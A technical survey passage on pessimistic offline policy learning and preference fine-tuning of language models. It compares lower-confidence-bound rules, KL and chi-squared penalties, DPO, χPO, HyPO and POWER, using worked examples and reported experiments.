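The loss from choosing π̂ instead of π is therefore at most 2m(π), twice π's margin. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof for the case where π is the best candidate. The bound doesn't depend on the margins of the chosen policy or the other candidates.

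Any candidate might turn out to be π̂, so the proof requires that no candidate's estimate exceed its true value by more than its margin. This gives every candidate a valid lower bound. The bound has to be close to the true value only for the policy we want to compete with, so that policy's estimate also must not be too low.

A greedy learner, which picks the highest estimate, has no such protection. Jin and colleagues split its loss against the best policy π* into three parts:

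loss = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

In the three-reply log, the best reply is B and the greedy learner picks C, so the parts are about −0.04, −0.06 and 0.40, which add up to the loss of 0.30. The loss comes from the last part, which is the error in the estimate for whichever policy looked best. The only general way to limit this error in advance is to limit the error for every candidate, so the greedy guarantee is twice the largest margin among all candidates.

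### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

The guarantees also differ in what the log must contain. For problems with many steps, Jiang and Xie prove a bound for a greedy method that grows with √(C/n), where C is the largest coverage coefficient of any candidate policy. For a pessimistic method, C is the coefficient of the comparison policy alone. They call these requirements all-policy and single-policy coverage.

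It can be impossible to design a log that covers every policy well. Suppose an assistant chooses one of three replies at each of ten turns, and every sequence of choices leads to a different conversation. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. Their shares of the log add up to at most 1, so at least one sequence has a share of 1/59,049 or less, and the policy that follows it has a coefficient of at least 59,049. If a good sequence makes up 5% of the log, the policy that follows it has a coefficient of only 20. Because the bounds scale with the square root of the coefficient, the bound against that policy is about 54 times smaller than the greedy bound.

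The learner's loss is also limited when the log covers a good policy but not the best one. Jin and colleagues prove that, for every candidate policy π, the learner's loss is at most π's loss plus twice π's margin, 2m(π). If the best policy is almost absent from the log but a policy two points worse is common, the learner loses at most two points plus twice the second policy's margin.

Covered actions can still be missing from a log by chance. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that the average loss from this is at most 4SC/(9N), where S is the number of distinct situations, C is the comparison policy's largest importance weight and N is the number of records. With 100 situations, a largest weight of 10 and 10,000 records, the limit is about 0.044. This limit is useful only if situations recur, because otherwise S grows as fast as N.

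### The rule on the three-reply log

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. For all three lower bounds to hold with 95% probability, we can allow each a third of the 5% risk of failure. The margin for a reply that appears n times in the log is then √(ln(3/0.05)/(2n)).

| Reply | Times given | Observed rate | Margin | Lower bound | True rate |
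|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.63 | 0.048 | 0.582 | 0.63 |
| B | 95 | 0.74 | 0.147 | 0.590 | 0.70 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.40 |

The rule picks B, the best reply, even though the logging policy gave A more than nine times as often. Choosing cautiously therefore differs from imitating the most common action. It also differs from applying a fixed threshold to propensities, because the margins shrink as the log grows. With 100,000 requests, C's margin would be only 0.064.

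However, B wins by only 0.008. If we multiply all three margins by the same factor, the rule picks B for any factor between about 0.13 and 1.08. Below that range it picks C, and above it A. Small margins are enough to avoid C, the disastrous choice, but widening the current margins by more than about 8% makes the rule pick A, which is seven points worse than B.

Part of the problem is that Hoeffding's inequality is crude, since it uses only the range and number of the ratings. Exact bounds for yes-or-no outcomes, calculated from the same records, are about 0.595 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.25 for C, which gives B a clearer lead.

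### From counterfactual risk minimisation to offline reinforcement learning

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, developed this idea with search engines and advertising systems in mind, and tested it on classification problems in which an item can have several labels. They pointed out that importance weighting estimates some policies far more precisely than others, and that a learner should take account of this when it chooses. Their rule caps the weights at M and subtracts a penalty based on the variance of the weighted feedback. For feedback between 0 and 1, it amounts to

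maximise V̂_M(π) − λ · √(variance of the weighted feedback / n)

where λ sets the degree of caution. As a starting point for M, they suggest the largest propensity divided by the smallest, which is 180 in the three-reply log. With λ = 1, the scores are then 0.61 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.36 for C, so this rule also picks B.

The penalty doesn't help with actions missing from the log. A policy that always gives a new reply, D, has an estimate of zero, as with plain weighting, and its variance is also zero. If corrections count as −1 and acceptances as 0, the policy gets a perfect score with no apparent uncertainty. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore require rescaling the scores so that missing actions get the worst one.

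Too much caution leads to the same mistake even on the right scale. When λ is above about 36, the penalised scores of A, B and C are all negative, so D is chosen with a score of zero. To avoid this, Swaminathan and Joachims recommend choosing λ small enough that the logging policy's score stays better than zero.

In 2020 and 2021, researchers applied the same principle to offline reinforcement learning, where a system acts many times in a row. A learner there usually estimates an action's value partly from its own estimates of what will happen later, so an overestimate at one step can raise the estimates for earlier steps. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes the basic remedy, which is to subtract an uncertainty term at every step. When there are few situations and actions, the term is roughly proportional to 1/√(number of records of that action in that situation).

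A 2021 theorem by Jin, Yang and Wang, which Che presents, has the same form as the three-step proof. The loss against a covered policy is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path that policy would take. If each of ten steps has a margin of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.4. The theorem assumes that the rewards and the system's transitions between situations are linear in known features. Without such structure, a learner can't attach a valid margin to situations it has never seen.

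Practical methods depart from this theory. Conservative Q-learning (2020) trains a neural network to fit the logged outcomes while lowering its value estimates for chosen actions. Che calls it one of the best-performing offline methods, but notes that it doesn't meet the theory's requirement that estimates stay within a region likely to contain the true value. Its estimates may therefore be low without being valid lower bounds.

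### Pessimistic policy learning

In a 2025 *Annals of Statistics* paper, Jin and colleagues returned to single-step problems and removed the assumptions about how outcomes depend on situations. They compute their margins from the propensities, so they don't need a correct outcome model.

Their value estimate is the doubly robust one from the previous section, with plain weighting as a special case. A policy that would take an impossible action in any logged situation gets an estimate of minus infinity, which excludes it. The method applies to policies that choose one action in each situation. For such a policy, let pᵢ be the propensity of the action it would take in the i-th logged situation. The margin is a constant b times the largest of three quantities:

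s₁ = (1/n) · √(sum of 1/pᵢ² over records where the logged action is the policy's own)

s₂ = (1/n) · √(sum of 1/pᵢ over all records)

s₃ = (1/n) · (sum of 1/pᵢ³ over all records)^(1/4)

The first quantity bounds the uncertainty that comes from people's reactions to the logged actions. The second also accounts for randomness in which actions the logging policy took, and the third covers random error in the first. None of them uses the ratings, so a lucky run of good ratings cannot shrink the margin.

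In the three-reply log, the largest quantity for each reply is one divided by the square root of its count, which is 0.033 for A, 0.103 for B and 0.447 for C. With b = 1, the lower bounds are 0.60, 0.63 and 0.35, so the rule picks B.

The difficulty is the constant b, which the theorem requires to be about 55 here for all the margins to hold at once with 95% probability. The margins are then 1.8 for A, 5.6 for B and 24 for C, all larger than the highest possible acceptance rate of 1. The rule picks A, but the guarantee puts no useful limit on the loss. The log would need roughly 20 million requests for the theorem to limit the loss against "always B" to 0.1.

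Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. If the best policy's actions have propensities of at least C*, then for any learner there is a problem on which its average loss is at least

0.12 · √(d / (C* · n))

where d measures how rich the set of candidate policies is. Their upper bound has the same form apart from logarithms and a much larger constant. With the best reply's propensity of 0.095, 1,000 records and d = 1, the lower limit is about 0.012. The two results match in how they change with coverage and sample size, and leave a wide gap in the actual numbers for a log this small.

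In practice, Jin and colleagues choose b by cross-validation. They train policies with several values of b on one part of the log and estimate each policy's value on another part. This works well in their simulations, but the theorem no longer applies. They then pick the policy with the highest estimate without subtracting a margin, so a reply like C could still win by luck. The risk is smaller than in a greedy search over thousands of policies because they compare only a few.

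The method also applies to logs from a system that was learning as it went. Such a system tries actions less often once they seem poor, so some propensities fall towards zero. Earlier guarantees required every action's propensity to stay above a known limit, while the pessimistic one requires this only for the best policy's actions. The learner needs the propensities for each step, because nobody can work them out afterwards from a single run without strong assumptions.

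In simulations, pessimism helped when some actions were logged much more often than others. In a test with five actions and 1,000 repetitions, the greedy learner often missed the best action even when it made up 90% of the log, because a rare action looked better by chance. The pessimistic learner largely avoided this mistake. When the best action made up 10% of the log and the second best 80%, both learners tended to miss the best one, but the pessimistic learner settled on the second best. When each action made up 20% of the log, the two did about equally well.

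Harder simulations had ten actions and a policy that depended on the situation. When the log rarely contained the best actions, both methods did poorly. When coverage alternated between good and poor actions, a small penalty helped, but a large one could make results worse.

Jin and colleagues then used 33 real classification data sets. They treated each class label as an action, with a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other, plus a little random noise. A simulated learning system collected the log, keeping every action's propensity at or above n^(−α)/K, where n is the number of records and K is the number of actions. With 10,000 records and ten actions, this minimum is about 0.016 for α = 0.2, 0.001 for α = 0.5 and 0.00006 for α = 0.8. The researchers chose b by cross-validation and tested the learned policies on held-out data.

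Pessimism beat the greedy method on many of the data sets, most clearly for α = 0.5 and 0.8. For α = 0.2 the two were about equal, which is consistent with the theory for cases where no action is very rare. The features and labels were real, but the logging and rewards were simulated. The propensities were also known exactly, which is rarely true for logs of human ratings.

### When the margin is wrong

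The proof fails if the lower bound of even one poor policy is too high. The rule chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, so it will tend to choose such a policy, just as a greedy learner tends to choose one whose estimate is too high.

Setting the margin to a multiple of the standard error calculated from each reply's own ratings is unsafe, though it is a natural choice. If users happen to accept C all five times, the ratings don't vary, so the calculated standard error is zero and the lower bound is 1. That happens only about 1% of the time for one such reply. With a hundred replies like C, each tried five times, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 64%, and a rule meant to be cautious then picks such a reply.

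More sophisticated intervals can also fail where overlap is poor. In a case study with artificially reduced overlap, *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* found that standard large-sample intervals for a doubly robust estimate stopped containing the true effect as overlap got worse. Intervals that assume a limit on how fast effects change between similar people did contain the true effect in the poorly covered region, but they are wider and depend on the assumed limit.

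Valid margins are even harder to get for neural networks. Jiang and Xie describe a common shortcut that takes the features from a network's last layer and computes the margin as if the problem were linear in them. This breaks the guarantee because the network learned those features from the same log. Another approach trains two networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. Che points out that this equals their average minus half the gap between them, so half the gap acts as the margin. That margin is zero if both networks make the same mistake.

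Errors in estimated propensities cause a different failure, because the margin in pessimistic policy learning is computed from the propensities and measures sampling error, not mistakes in the propensities themselves. Suppose the log lists C's propensity as 0.0025, half its true value. With plain weighting and b = 1, both the estimate and the margin for C double, so its lower bound rises from 0.35 to 0.71. That is higher than B's 0.63, so the rule picks C.

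Jin and colleagues leave estimated propensities to future work and explain why they are hard to handle. For actions that rarely appear in the data, it is unclear how to measure the error in the estimated propensities or how that error affects the value estimate. Even with answers to both, one would still have to derive a valid margin for each policy.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a policy decline to decide in some cases. Its version for unknown propensities adds a term for estimation error to the margin and divides the margin by a minimum propensity, which it takes as an input. In the three-reply log, C's propensity of 1/200 makes the margin 200 times larger, even for a comparison between A and B. This version therefore again requires every action to be reasonably common.

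### When there are too many candidate policies

Margins that hold for many policies at once have to be wider than margins for a few. In the three-reply log, splitting the 5% risk over six replies instead of three would widen the Hoeffding margins enough to change the choice from B to A, even if nobody seriously considered the other three. Exact bounds would still lead to B, so better margins can partly offset the effect of adding policies.

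Most policies choose different actions in different situations, which makes counting them impractical. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) restates Swaminathan and Joachims's bound compactly, with the main part of the margin proportional to √(variance × complexity / n), where n is the number of records. If the set of policies becomes four times as complex, this part doubles, and it takes four times as many records to bring it back down.

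The original bound also contains a term that grows with the cap M and is the same for every policy. With three candidate policies, 1,000 records and a cap of 180, this term alone is about 17, although the true value lies between 0 and 1. Users therefore have to tune λ, much as Jin and colleagues tune b.

Jin and colleagues measure how complex the set of candidate policies is by its Natarajan dimension, the d in their lower limit. Roughly, d is the largest number of situations for which the candidates include every possible combination of choices between two given actions. If the only candidates are "always A", "always B" and "always C", d is 1. If a policy can respond to each of 1,000 prompts independently, d is at least 1,000.

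With 1,000 records and a best-policy propensity of 0.095, a dimension of 142 raises the lower limit on the average loss to nearly 0.15. No choice of margin can remove that loss in the worst case. A single margin for every possible policy is therefore of little use for a language model that can adapt each response to its prompt. A developer can restrict the choice to a few policies, such as specific trained models or settings, at the risk of leaving out a better one. Jin and colleagues restrict the choice to small decision trees in their simulations. A developer can instead assume that similar responses earn similar ratings, at the risk that the model of those ratings is wrong.

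### Is the lower bound the right thing to maximise?

Even with perfect margins, ranking policies by their lowest plausible value is only one way to be cautious. Another is to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best policy available. When the values are known, minimising regret and maximising value lead to the same policy. Jiang and Xie show that the two choices can differ once we prepare for the worst case.

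They illustrate this with two actions, and the following numbers fit their example. The true value of action 1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and that of action 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower-bound rule picks action 1. Its worst-case regret is 0.3, which occurs if action 1 is worth 0.5 and action 2 is worth 0.8. Action 2 has the same worst-case regret, since it may be worth 0.4 while action 1 is worth 0.7. Choosing between them with equal probability halves the worst-case regret to 0.15, because the policy takes the better action half the time. The lower-bound rule rejects this mixture because its lowest plausible value is 0.45, below action 1's 0.5.

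The regret criterion does less well on the three-reply log. Hoeffding margins in both directions put A's acceptance rate between 0.58 and 0.68, B's between 0.59 and 0.88, and C's between 0.16 and 1. "Always B" has a worst-case regret of 0.41, because C's rate could be 1 while B's is only 0.59. Giving B 64% of the time and C 36% lowers the worst-case regret to 0.26, the smallest of any policy. But this policy's true acceptance rate is about 59%, lower than the logging policy's 64%.

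So using the criterion that protects against missing a good option means giving a barely tested reply to more than a third of users. That might be reasonable in an experiment, where the results would soon show that C is poor. It is hard to defend when the policy will run unchanged or when a bad reply does lasting harm. Jiang and Xie treat the criterion as a design choice and describe a third option, maximising the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy.

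A related objection is to the claim that pessimism is optimal. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) considers a worst case in which any action may be the best, including the one with the fewest records. Every method's loss can then be as large as a constant times 1/√(smallest count). Suitably adjusted rules all achieve this rate, even an optimistic one that picks the action with the highest upper bound. The paper concludes that there is no agreed criterion for choosing between them.

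This doesn't contradict the lower limit of Jin and colleagues, who consider only problems where the log covers the best policy to a stated degree. Pessimism works better if the logging policy already took good actions fairly often. It does badly when the best action is the rarest. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) uses this case to prove a lower limit on pessimism's worst-case regret. Suppose users would always accept C, and it has five acceptances in five trials. Its Hoeffding lower bound would still be only 0.36, so the rule would pick B and lose 30 points. Logs from doctors or established products probably favour decent actions, but a new and better option will be rare in them at first.

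The case for pessimism also weakens if the aim is to do well on average rather than in the worst case. Suppose a learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good each action might be, and updates it using the log. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that picking the action with the highest average under the updated distribution gives the smallest expected loss of any rule, pessimistic ones included. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) calls relying on lower bounds "inherently flawed" for this kind of aim. Its method directly minimises an upper limit on the regret.

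This rule differs from the greedy rule that failed in the three-reply log because the prior pulls estimates based on few records towards its own average. If every acceptance rate is equally likely beforehand, updating has the same effect as adding one acceptance and one correction to each reply's record. The averages become 0.63 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.71 for C, so the learner narrowly prefers B even without subtracting a margin. A prior that favours high acceptance rates, equivalent to adding four acceptances and one correction, gives 0.74 for B and 0.80 for C, so the learner picks C. The choice is optimal only if the prior is right, and for C this second prior has as much weight as the five records in the log.

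## Does keeping a language model close to its starting point make it cautious enough?

Ranking policies by their lower bounds requires a valid margin of error for each one, and nobody can compute that for every policy a language model could become. Most developers rely instead on a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model also wrote the logged responses, the penalty discourages poorly covered responses, because the responses that model rarely gives are also rare in the log. But the penalty grows slowly as coverage gets worse, and DPO applies it only to responses in the log. If another model wrote the log, the penalty still measures distance from the reference model instead of from the model that wrote the responses.

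### Logarithms and ratios

Suppose the reference model is the policy that produced the three-reply log. The table gives the distance from that policy to each of the simplest alternatives, using two different measures.

| Policy | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Always C | 200 | 5.3 |

"Always C" needs 19 times as many records as "always B" for the same guarantee, but its KL divergence is only a little more than twice as high. If C were ten times rarer, its KL divergence would rise by only 2.3.

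Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (w − 1)² over responses from the reference model. Here w is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so it is the coverage coefficient on another scale. The objective becomes

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · C(π)

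The KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score, and rescales. The chi-squared penalty multiplies it by (r − λ)/(2β), or by zero if r is below λ, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Above λ, this multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. The next table applies both penalties to the observed acceptance rates of the three replies.

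| Penalty strength β | KL: share of C | KL: true acceptance rate | Chi-squared: share of C | Chi-squared: true acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | over 99.9% | 0.40 | 8.0% | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 0.41 | 4.5% | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 8.1% | 0.64 | 1.3% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.64 | 0.9% | 0.64 |

The coverage coefficient is a natural measure of caution because it limits how much errors in the learned scores can affect a new policy. If ε is the typical (root mean squared) error on the logging policy's responses, the average error on a policy's own responses is at most ε · √C(π). In the three-reply log, ε is about 0.03, so the limit for "always C" is 0.43, and the actual error is 0.40. Huang and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not limit the error in this way.

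This also explains how the penalty works as a lower confidence bound. For any β above zero,

ε · √C(π) ≤ β · C(π) + ε²/(4β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Apart from that constant, subtracting β · C(π) takes off at least the policy's margin of error.

### What tuning can fix

A KL penalty can keep C rare if β is large enough. At β = 0.1, C's probability is about 2%, but B's is only 23%, because any setting that strongly favours B favours C even more. The best KL setting, with β around 0.06, reaches a true acceptance rate of 0.643, compared with 0.636 for the logging policy. The best chi-squared setting reaches 0.677, and always choosing B would reach 0.70.

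The chi-squared penalty needs tuning too. If β is below about 0.00016, the policy always gives C. We can't find a good value by maximising the acceptance rate estimated from the log, because that estimate rises towards 0.80 as the policy approaches "always C". A fixed β also doesn't adjust to the size of the log, so developers have to lower it as more feedback arrives.

The two penalties hardly differ for small changes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls KL strictly suboptimal in the worst case, but notes that the difference is limited if the candidate policies can't move far from the reference model. In the earlier two-token example, where the new policy's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 instead of equal, both divergences are about 0.005 for one token. Over 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is only 5, but the coverage coefficient is about 21,000. So for long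 responses, coverage can be very poor even when the KL divergence looks modest.

These comparisons judge a policy only by the feedback it earns, but some developers also value closeness to the reference model for its own sake. When the goal includes the KL penalty, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that it is necessary and sufficient for learning that the logged data cover the best policy under that goal. This result concerns what a suitable method can achieve, and does not imply that simply maximising a learned score minus a KL penalty is enough.

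### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build their penalty into DPO, so that developers don't need a separate reward model. DPO relies on an equation that recovers the reward from the best policy. For a penalty equal to the average of f(w) over the reference model's responses, the equation is

r(x, y) = β · f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + Z(x)

where f′ is the slope of f and Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. For KL, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, which gives DPO. For the chi-squared divergence, f′(w) = w − 1.

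The equation holds only if the best policy gives every response some probability, and a chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero. In the three-reply log this happens to A when β is 0.005. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty back. Its slope becomes infinitely steep near zero, which keeps every probability positive, while the chi-squared part provides the caution. Apart from constants, the combined slope is

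φ(w) = w + log w

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO:

loss = −Σ log σ( clip[ β · φ(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β · φ(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

This is the DPO loss with φ in place of the logarithm and the difference clipped to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible reward. If β is 0.1 and the comparisons imply that one response has a reward 1 higher than another whose ratio is 1, DPO gives the better response a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while χPO gives it a ratio of 8.8.

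The best policy under a KL penalty can make a response on the order of e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. Under the combined penalty, this ratio is at most 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that limit is 21, which is also the largest importance weight that best-of-21 selection can produce. The policy can therefore still improve considerably, but it can't make a response thousands of times more likely.

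The main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π. If β suits π, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ constant · B · e^(2R) · √( C(π) · log(N/δ) / n )

where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of candidate policies and B is a limit on the reward differences that any candidate implies. Only the coverage of π matters, so this is a single-policy guarantee. The right β depends on C(π), which developers may not know. A choice that doesn't use it gives a weaker bound, with C(π) in place of its square root. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley-Terry model and is about 7 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5.

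The theorem also assumes that the reference model generated both responses in every comparison, that the candidate policies include the best one under the combined penalty, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee if people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

An example with four possible responses and n comparisons illustrates the difference from DPO. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one is worth 1 and the other 0. The rest of the probability goes to a fourth response, worth 0. When n is large, about 13.5% of logs contain neither rare response, so the learner may guess wrongly which of them is good. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β at about 0.072, DPO gives the worthless rare response half its probability,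 and its average value is 0.25 lower than that of always giving the safe response.

A larger β reduces this risk but keeps the policy from improving elsewhere. In an extended version of the example with n comparisons, DPO's loss shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any choice of β, while χPO's loss shrinks like 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

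### The summarisation experiment

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1b, a model with about one billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the training data on 512 prompts. The table shows average win rates over three training runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the training comparisons.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
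|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO collapses when the penalty is weak or training is long, and χPO mostly doesn't, but at their best settings the two are within one standard error of each other. On this task, a developer who sets β well and stops early gains little from the new penalty. Its main benefit is that performance drops less when the settings are wrong.

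The comparison also somewhat favors χPO, which had two extra settings to tune that DPO lacked. Large ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced w in φ with a power of w. They tried powers of 1 and 1/4, along with two weights for the KL part. Five of the six results appear to use the power 1/4, which gives a penalty between KL and chi-squared in strength. Huang and colleagues say a similar guarantee holds for this version, but it improves more slowly as the log grows.

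### Where DPO has no penalty at all

DPO has another weakness that would remain even if KL were the right measure of distance. Its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty on everything the new policy writes, but the final loss contains only logged responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the trained policy can then move arbitrarily far from the starting model.

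The proof uses three responses, and the reference model generates only the first two. Suppose the rewards that DPO implies for those two are each 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, each probability is then e^(−0.1) times what it should be, so the two add up to about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% must go to the third response. The reference model never generates that response, so the KL divergence is infinite, even though the policy fits the logged responses almost perfectly.

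A real language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the KL divergence would be finite. But if the third response had a reference probability of e^(−200), that response would add nearly 19 to it.

The older method, which trains a reward model and then penalises divergence from the starting model on the new policy's own responses, avoids this. Song and colleagues show that if learned rewards stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β. They also prove that its loss is limited if the log covers every policy within that distance, whereas DPO needs a log that covers every policy.

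Limiting the KL divergence doesn't ensure coverage. Song and colleagues calculate that when the divergence is K, a response with probability p under the new policy can be up to e^(K/p) times as likely as it was under the starting model. With K = 2 and p = 0.1, that is about 485 million times. They therefore doubt that the older method has a single-policy guarantee, though they leave the proof to future work.

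Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty on newly generated responses. This requires generating text during training but not collecting new human judgments. They tested it on the same kind of summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
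| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced the drift and improved the summaries, but the divergences remained large. Its win rates were also below those of PPO, which trains against a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) likewise attributes the gap between offline and online methods to a penalty computed on old responses. It proposes reweighting those responses, which brings back the problem of large importance weights.

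### Does an added imitation loss help?

Another way to keep probability from drifting to unlogged responses is to also train the model to imitate the preferred responses. The experiment with user edits did this by combining imitation with DPO. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for doing so.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the log holds one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is smallest when b has zero probability, whatever positive probability a has. A policy that gives a and c with probability one half each therefore fits the log perfectly. If we add −log π(a) to the loss, the policy that minimizes the total loss always gives a.

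The theory starts from a worst case. For each policy, an imagined opponent picks a reward model that makes the policy look poor compared with a baseline but still fits the logged comparisons reasonably well. The learner then picks the policy that does best against this opponent. Finding it directly is hard, so Liu and colleagues reverse the order and choose the reward model first. The best policy for any given reward model has the familiar formula from the KL-penalised objective, and what remains is

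loss = DPO loss − ηβ · (average of log π(y⁺|x))

where η sets the weight of the imitation term and the baseline is the distribution of winning responses. They prove that the loss against a well-covered policy shrinks like 1/√n. In this guarantee, coverage refers to the log itself, so the reference model need not have written the responses.

In tests with two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 picked the combined method's answers over DPO's on 56% of 150 prompts for one model and 54% for the other. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The combined method clearly raised the probability of the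 winning responses, which DPO alone tends to lower.

Huang and colleagues dispute the guarantee. Reversing the order of the two choices requires the set of reward models to be convex or nearly convex. Roughly, this means that a mixture of two models in the set is no better for the opponent than some single model in it. They argue that sets of neural networks don't meet this condition. In the extended version of their four-response example, the log can again lack both rare responses. The imitation loss is then the same whichever rare response the learner believes is good, so it can't correct a wrong guess. If β is small, the policy does at least 1/16 worse than always giving the safe response, whatever the weight of the imitation term.

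Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that this example requires training to change the parameters for responses absent from the log, which gradient-based training would not do if each response had its own parameters. But a language model's responses share parameters, so training on some of them changes the probabilities of others. The example shows that an imitation loss gives no general guarantee, but not how often the loss fails in practice.

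In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) describe a similar added term as a way to stop the optimisation from degenerating when the log contains few kinds of responses. But their guarantee still assumes that the log covers the policy they want to match, so the term doesn't make up for missing comparisons.

### When another model wrote the log

When developers fine-tune a model on comparisons of other models' responses, distance from the reference model no longer indicates coverage. Suppose a new model gives replies A, B and C a third of the time each, and we fine-tune it using the acceptance rates from the three-reply log. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.01, it ends up giving C all the time. With β = 0.1, it gives C 46% of the time under chi-squared and 58% under KL. The true acceptance rate under chi-squared with β = 0.1 is about 55%,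 down from 58% before fine-tuning.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that such logs lead to two types of error. In the first, which they call Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good. Nearly the whole log concerns good responses, and a bad one appears in a single comparison, which it wins by chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 1 lower than its opponent's has a 27% chance of winning. DPO and several variants then favour the bad response, as does χPO if β is at most 1/3. However many other comparisons the log contains, there is at least a 10% chance that the resulting policy is more than 0.15 worse than the best one available.

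This can happen close to the starting model. In the illustration, the starting model gives each of three responses equal probability, and no candidate policy can raise any of them above about 58%. The KL divergence from the starting model therefore never exceeds 0.12, and the coverage coefficient relative to that model stays below 1.3.

The result doesn't contradict the chi-squared guarantee, which assumes that the starting model wrote the logged responses. If it had, the bad response would make up about a third of the log instead of appearing once, and its low quality would soon be clear. Rashidinejad and Tian make this point, but they consider the assumption restrictive because developers often reuse existing data.

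In Type II reward hacking, a good response looks bad. The starting model already gives the best response often, but that response appears in the log only about once and loses its comparison by chance. Training then lowers its probability and makes a good model worse. Adding an imitation loss to DPO doesn't prevent this. A lower confidence bound computed from the log wouldn't either, because it would also rank that response low and can't take into account the high probability the starting model gives it.

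Staying close to the starting model can also keep the learner from adopting good responses. Both penalties discourage a response that is rare under the starting model, even if it is common in the log and clearly good. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) makes a related criticism of DPO, that its constraint can be too conservative if poor data shaped the policy that training has to stay close to.

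### POWER and changing labels

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each type of error. For Type I they replace the KL penalty with weighted entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses and doesn't refer to the starting model. They combine it with the same kind of imagined opponent that Liu and colleagues use. The weight they recommend is one divided by the response's length |y|. The resulting method, called POWER, maximises the average of

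log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻| + 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻| ] ) + ηβ · log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺|

The last term again rewards imitating the winning responses. In the Type I example, good responses win many comparisons and the bad one wins only once, so imitation outweighs that lucky win. With 1,000 comparisons, any η above about 0.005 recovers the best policy. POWER's guarantee applies to any policy that the log covers well, but the practical form of POWER also depends on reversing the order of the two choices, so the dispute over convexity applies to it too.

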